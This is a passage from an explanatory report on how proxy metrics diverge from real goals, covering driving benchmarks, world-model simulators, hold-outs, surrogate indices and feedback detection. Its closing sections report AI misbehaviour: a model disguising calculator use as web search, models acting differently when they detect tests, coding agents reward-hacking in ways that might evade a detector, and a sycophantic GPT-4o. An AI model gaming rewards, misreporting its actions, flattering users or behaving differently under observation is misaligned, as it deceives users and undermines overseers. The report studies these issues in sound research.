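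This is compatible with the conflict Dauner and colleagues found. Waymo compared larger and smaller versions of one design, which probably share many strengths and weaknesses, while Dauner and colleagues compared neural networks with hand-written rules. Wang and colleagues report that the relationship Waymo found does not hold between different designs. An open-loop score may therefore reliably indicate whether a larger version of the same model is better, but not whether a new kind of model is.

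It also helps if a benchmark scores the consequences of a planner's actions. NAVSIM does this, and its developers found that its scores correlated with closed-loop results in nuPlan's simulator. Replacing recorded traffic with reactive traffic in the closed-loop simulation had little effect on the correlation. Ignoring other cars' reactions may therefore matter less than failing to carry a planner's own mistakes forward, although the developers suggest that the two kinds of traffic may have been about equally difficult.

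A benchmark that correlated well with the intended goal in the past may stop doing so once developers optimise for it. In one small example, PDM-Hybrid's learned correction raised the open-loop score by changing a part of the plan that had no effect on driving. Wang and colleagues warn that planners could come to exploit NAVSIM too. Their correlation of 0.90 is also between NAVSIM scores and scores from another simulator, and neither measures how a planner drives on a real road.

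### Errors in the simulator

A closed-loop test needs an environment that responds to the system, and those responses can be wrong. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan, notes that the benchmark's reactive traffic follows rules similar to IDM's. This might give IDM an unfair advantage when it is the planner being tested. Dauner and colleagues' results suggest any advantage was small, since IDM scored 77 with reactive traffic and 76 with recorded traffic.

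The same experiments show why simulated scores need careful reading. A replay of the human driver's path scored 94 with recorded traffic but only 80 with reactive traffic. PDM-Closed scored 92 in reactive traffic, but this does not show that it drives better than the human, because the human would have responded when simulated cars departed from the recording, and the replay could not.

Scoring rules can also change a planner's score without any change in its driving. One planner on Bench2Drive scored 65.89 under rules that penalized slow driving and 73.86 under rules that reported slow driving separately and allowed more time. Images from simulators based on computer graphics also don't look quite like those from real cameras. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore recommends testing a planner on at least one benchmark based on real recordings and one closed-loop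 benchmark with reactive traffic.

Learned world models can produce more realistic images, but they also make errors like those that fooled the Doom controllers. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes objects that appear or vanish, rooms that slowly change shape, and identical actions that have different results at different times. Only 6 of the 163 world models and related systems it examined let a user look up facts such as an object's position or physical properties while the model was running. Without such facts, a tester has to judge from the video whether the robot succeeded. In WorldArena, a vision-language model made this judgement, and both world models tested as stand-ins for a simulator gave success rates that were too high.

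*ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct this optimism, which Yin and colleagues had also found in a world model trained mostly on successful attempts. It adds 71 hours of simulated data that include many failures. Its model also predicts the robot's joint positions as well as several camera views, since a robot policy needs both to choose its next action. The paper then compares predicted and real success rates for three robot policies on four tasks.

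| World model | Correlation with real success rates |
|---|---|
| ProWorld | 0.95 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.67 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.33 |

The failure data accounted for little of ProWorld's lead, since the correlation was already 0.93 without them. Their main benefit was to reduce the overestimates for policies that often fail. The best-fitting line between real and predicted success rates, in percentage points, changed from

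predicted = 0.76 × real + 18.41

to

predicted = 0.82 × real + 10.53.

On the second line, a policy with a true success rate of 10% appears to succeed about 19% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% appears to succeed about 84% of the time, so the predicted rates can be wrong even when the correlation is high. The correlation also comes from only 12 combinations of policy and task, and part of it may arise because some tasks are easier for every policy. That part would not help a developer choose between two policies for the same task.

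A world model that works as a test environment in one setting may fail in another. Across five versions of one policy, WorldArena found a strong correlation between Ctrl-World's success rates and those of a physics simulator. In ProWorld's tests against real robots, with different policies and tasks, the correlation was 0.33. A developer would therefore need some real trials with similar policies and tasks before relying on either result, and would need to repeat them after using the world model to select or train new policies, because selection favours policies that benefit from the model's errors.

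## How can the divergence be detected in a deployed system?

After a video service releases a new recommender, its logs show how long people watch. The service also needs a comparison group to estimate how long the same people would have watched with the old recommender, and a measure other than minutes watched to learn how much of their viewing they are glad of.

### Long-term hold-outs

A long-term hold-out is a randomly chosen group of users who keep the old version for months or years. Holidays and other outside events affect both groups, so a lasting difference between them is an effect of the new version. The two-year Facebook test in which users became more active and then less active used a long-term hold-out. Sigerson and colleagues also report a Pinterest test in which badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but by only 2.5% after more than a year.

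A hold-out compares only what the service records, so if the service records only minutes watched, the comparison can't show whether viewers regret watching. Both groups also watch videos by the same creators. If creators pad their videos to suit the new recommender, people using the old recommender see the padding too, and the comparison misses that harm.

Companies rarely leave the new version unchanged for a year, so the final difference between its users and the hold-out group often reflects many changes at once. If a recommender retrains on everyone's data, the new version can also affect the hold-out group. Separating the two groups' data avoids this, but may create differences that would disappear after a full launch.

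### How many users a comparison needs

A common rule for the number of people in each of two equal groups is

n ≈ 16σ²/d²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

If valued viewing has a standard deviation of 50 minutes a week, a change of 1 minute is 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting it takes 40,000 people per group. Delay and concentrated harm increase the number:

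| What happens | Average effect measured, in standard deviations | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone changes by 0.02 | 0.02 | 40,000 |
| Everyone will change by 0.02, but only 15% of the effect has appeared | 0.003 | 1.8 million |
| 2% of users change by 0.2 | 0.004 | 1 million |
| 2% of users change by 0.02 | 0.0004 | 100 million |

In the third row, a service that could identify the vulnerable 2% in advance would need only 400 of them per group, which a random sample of 20,000 users would provide. A hold-out can also be smaller than the rule suggests if the company compares it with millions of other users, because the larger group adds almost no noise. A comparison using a hold-out of 20,000 people can then be about as precise as one between two groups of 40,000.

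### Audits, separate measures and staged release

Choosing a better measure can do more to reveal divergence than adding users. In the shopping study of hindsight feedback, the two chatbots' ratings differed by about one point, but only after people learned the outcome. If those ratings had a standard deviation of 1, about 15 people per group would be enough to detect the difference.

A company can audit later outcomes on a small random sample, for example by checking whether travellers' bookings existed or asking viewers a month later what they were glad to have watched. People who left in annoyance may not answer, and the audit can also miss rare failures. If 3,000 audited cases contain no failures, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000.

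Developers can also track a measure that plays no part in training, as SpecBench does with its held-out tests. If the proxy rises while the separate measure stays flat or falls, the proxy's gains may not reflect progress toward the intended goal. Even if both rise, they may share a flaw. For example, a misleading title can increase both clicks and time on the page, because people need time to discover that it was misleading.

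In a staged release, the company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and stops if something goes wrong. This limits the damage from fast, common failures. It is less useful for slow failures, which will have barely begun to show if the company moves to the second stage after a week. Once everyone else has the new version, the company has no comparison group unless it has kept a hold-out of users on the old one.

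### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Companies that can't wait for a late outcome sometimes predict it from early measures, which statisticians call surrogates. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two datasets. An experiment records who received a treatment and what their early measures were. Older records link the same early measures to the long-term outcome Y. The surrogate index is

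μ(s, x) = the average of Y, in the older records, for people with early measures s and background x.

The researchers calculate this index for everyone in the experiment. The average index of the treated group minus that of the control group is their estimate of the long-term effect, and it is correct under three assumptions:

- Treatment is random, at least among people with the same background.
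- The early measures carry the whole effect, so that among people with the same s and x, knowing who received the treatment does not help to predict Y. This is the surrogacy assumption.
- The early measures predict Y in the same way in both datasets.

Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent product change usually violates the surrogacy assumption because it keeps affecting people after the early measurements end.

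Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They built the index from records in three other places and used it to try to predict Riverside's later results, which they had set aside.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Index's estimate of the nine-year effect (points) |
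|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true value, while assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate nearly twice as large as it should have been. After one quarter, the index was badly wrong but looked precise, with a standard error of 0.3, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.7. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

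Only the nine-year results could show that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term outcomes in several studies.

The Netflix comparison of two-week and two-month decisions, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), used a simple index of this kind to predict each outcome's 63-day average from its first 14 days. About 79% of the two-month results were not statistically significant, and a rule that never launched anything would have matched all of those, which makes the 95% agreement less impressive. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. The two-month results supported 79% of the launches the index recommended, and the index identified 65% of the launches those results supported.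 It never recommended a change that proved significantly harmful at two months.

An index can also be a better target than the early measures themselves. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from an index became indistinguishable from the effect on 18-month revenue. A policy that directly optimised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing policy.

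### When the predictor improves and the outcome gets worse

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate, and improving the surrogate helps people on average, yet the treatment harms them on average. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives an invented example about a drug for irregular heartbeats. The table applies the paper's probabilities to 1,000 patients of two kinds, whom doctors can't tell apart.

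| | Patients who depend on a regular heartbeat | Patients who rarely need one | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Regular heartbeat without the drug | 98% | 2% | 30.8% |
| Regular heartbeat with the drug | 79% | 99% | 93.0% |
| Survival if the heartbeat is irregular | 0% | 98% | 68.6% |
| Survival if the heartbeat is regular | 98% | 99% | 98.7% |
| Survival without the drug | 96.0% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
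| Survival with the drug | 77.4% | 99.0% | 92.5% |

The drug makes regular heartbeats three times as common. Giving everyone a regular heartbeat instead of an irregular one would raise survival by 30.1 points. But the drug mostly corrects the heartbeats of people who hardly benefit, and it causes irregular heartbeats in some people whose survival depends on regular ones, so survival falls by 4.9 points.

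A surrogate index would get the direction of the effect on survival wrong. Among untreated patients, 98.05% of those with a regular heartbeat survive, compared with 97.15% of those without one. Multiplying this 0.9-percentage-point difference by the 62.2-point rise in the share of patients with a regular heartbeat gives a predicted gain in survival of about 0.6 points.

The drug affects survival only through the heartbeat, so the surrogate carries the whole causal effect. The surrogacy assumption still fails because the drug changes which patients have an irregular heartbeat. Without the drug, nearly all patients with an irregular heartbeat are people who rarely need a regular one to survive, and 97% of them survive. With the drug, most are people who do need a regular heartbeat, and only 10% of the group survive.

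*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with better surrogate values must have better outcomes, the treatment must improve the surrogate across its whole range, and treated people must do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value. The example meets the first two conditions but not the third. Researchers can't check the third in a new experiment until they have the outcomes.

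Yin and colleagues derived another test, which applies when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. It requires data on untreated patients and a reliable estimate of how much the surrogate itself affects survival. In this example, that effect is 30.1 points, but it would have to exceed 37.2 to rule out harm.

Yin and colleagues cite a report that a drug that suppressed irregular heartbeats caused more than 50,000 deaths. Online, the hidden factor might be how much free time people have or how easily they form habits. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that such factors can let short-term engagement rise while long-term retention falls.

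A treatment can harm some people even when the surrogate paradox has been ruled out on average. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes cases in which a treatment worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate harms nobody, but the treatment still harms some people through a route other than the surrogate.

### Separating the system's influence from outside change

When a recommender's forecasts of viewing rise along with actual viewing, the recommender may be causing the rise, or people may have more time to watch. Two rounds of retraining can give an estimate of the feedback, but an outside change between the rounds distorts it. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) avoids this problem by adding small random amounts to the predictions a system uses.

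Suppose a service adds 1 minute to its forecasts for 5,000 randomly chosen videos and subtracts 1 minute from another 5,000. A week later, its new forecasts average 12.2 minutes for the first set and 11.0 for the second. The 2-minute difference in adjustments led to a 1.2-minute difference in forecasts, so the feedback strength is 0.6. A school holiday would raise both averages and leave the difference unchanged.

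If the new forecasts vary between videos with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.05. Halving the added amounts would require four times as many videos for the same precision. Doubling them would make the estimate more precise but the recommendations worse, a trade-off that *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes. The 2013 paper reports that the necessary noise is generally smaller than the predictor's natural noise.

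This experiment measures how much forecasts for particular videos reinforce themselves. If the recommender makes people watch more of everything, both sets of videos gain and the effect cancels out. The service would have to randomise users to detect that effect. If promoting some videos pushes others down the page, the difference between the two sets overstates how much a video would gain if nothing else changed.

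Engineers often use automatic drift detectors, which raise an alarm when incoming data change but don't identify the cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector for performative drift, which is change caused by the predictions themselves. Its method, CheckerBoard, replaces some of a model's decisions with an arbitrary pattern that reverses at regular intervals.

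A lender, for example, could use CheckerBoard to test whether approving applicants attracts more like them. It would approve applicants in one income band and reject those in the next, then swap the two after every 1,000 applications. If approvals attract similar applicants, the mix of applications should shift with each swap. Changes caused by a recession would be unlikely to follow that schedule. CheckerBoard compares the first and last cases in each interval, then tests whether the changes depend on the decisions.

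Gower-Winter and colleagues ran 50 simulations at each of several strengths of influence, with 100,000 cases in each run. These are the results when only one of two classes responded to predictions:

| Strength of influence | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 72% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

False alarm rates ranged from 0% to 20% across all the experiments. The researchers consider this low, but they had set the statistical threshold at 1%. If 100 of a company's 1,000 data streams had an influence of 0.01, the company would get 94 correct alarms and 90 false ones at the rates in the table.

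The tests also covered two standard detectors, ADWIN and DDM. ADWIN, which monitors incoming data for changes, detected all but the weakest influence from the deployed model, but it can't distinguish that influence from outside change. DDM, which monitors for rising errors, detected nothing because the feedback did not increase the model's errors and sometimes reduced them. Monitoring accuracy alone could therefore miss a system that is making people more predictable.

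CheckerBoard worked well on water-quality and loan data to which the researchers had added artificial feedback, but it failed on credit-card data in which only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. There was no real dataset with known performative drift to test it on. The method has to start before the model and its data settle into a stable state, after which there is no drift left to find. It also requires making some decisions wrong on purpose, which a lender might tolerate for small loans but a hospital could not for treatment.

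### Replaying real conversations before release

Chatbot developers can look for some problems before release by building tests from real conversations. OpenAI described such production evaluations in 2025 and published a larger study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), in June 2026. The researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write another. An AI grader then counted several kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations to check their forecasts.

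OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across the models studied, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a prohibited type of content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen for their difficulty.

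A simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation, because many rates hardly changed. The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software.

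Replaying conversations also makes a test harder to distinguish from real use. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests. This matters if models behave better in conversations they classify as tests.

Like the first version of NAVSIM, this method lets the new system act once in a situation that an older system helped create. It can't show how users would change after months with the new model, or whether they would be better off. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

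Outside researchers can run a weaker version on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the OpenAI study, forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports much larger errors for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

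### When the measure decides what ships

A company that uses a measure to choose between versions of a system is optimising that measure, even if it never uses it in training. Part of the problem is that a version can score well by luck. If a team tests 20 versions that are no better than the current one, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. The team could use a stricter threshold to allow for 20 comparisons, but it would then need about 75,000 people per group instead of 40,000 to detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. It would need fewer extra people if it consulted the measure less often.

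Fresh data also help guard against chance results. Sigerson and colleagues describe randomly splitting each past experiment into two parts when learning which early measures predict late ones. Without a split or some other correction, chance differences that affect both measures can look like a strong relationship, even if none of the tested changes had any effect. But a notification sent every seven days would raise day-7 engagement in both parts, so neither splitting nor retesting would expose that kind of gaming.

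Rotating the measures might reveal the divergence if the new measure does not share the old one's weakness. The evidence for this is indirect. YouTube has changed its main measure more than once, but to replace faulty ones, not to test rotation. Sigerson and colleagues report that surrogate measures can become outdated and often fail when companies apply them to a different kind of change, so there is reason to revalidate them regularly. Frequent rotation makes slow declines harder to follow, so a company would still need to keep some measures fixed.

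Using a detector to select models can make the detector less reliable. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small classifier to find reward hacking in coding agents' logs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 83% of hacks when it had access to the agents' written reasoning. A version trained without the reasoning caught 23%. If a company kept only agents that passed the first detector, it could end up favouring agents that hack without writing about it, although the study did not test this.

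Human reviewers can use information that a fixed measure leaves out. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought it appropriate to adjust a forecast when people know how a new experiment differs from past ones. They also preferred simple measures, partly because staff need to explain why a number moved. A reviewer who learns that day-7 engagement rose because of a notification on day 7 can discount the gain. Cursor's staff similarly caught the fall in editing. These reports from practice don't establish how often reviewers are right when the metrics are wrong. Reviewers also need the authority to stop a release. OpenAI, for example, launched the sycophantic GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.
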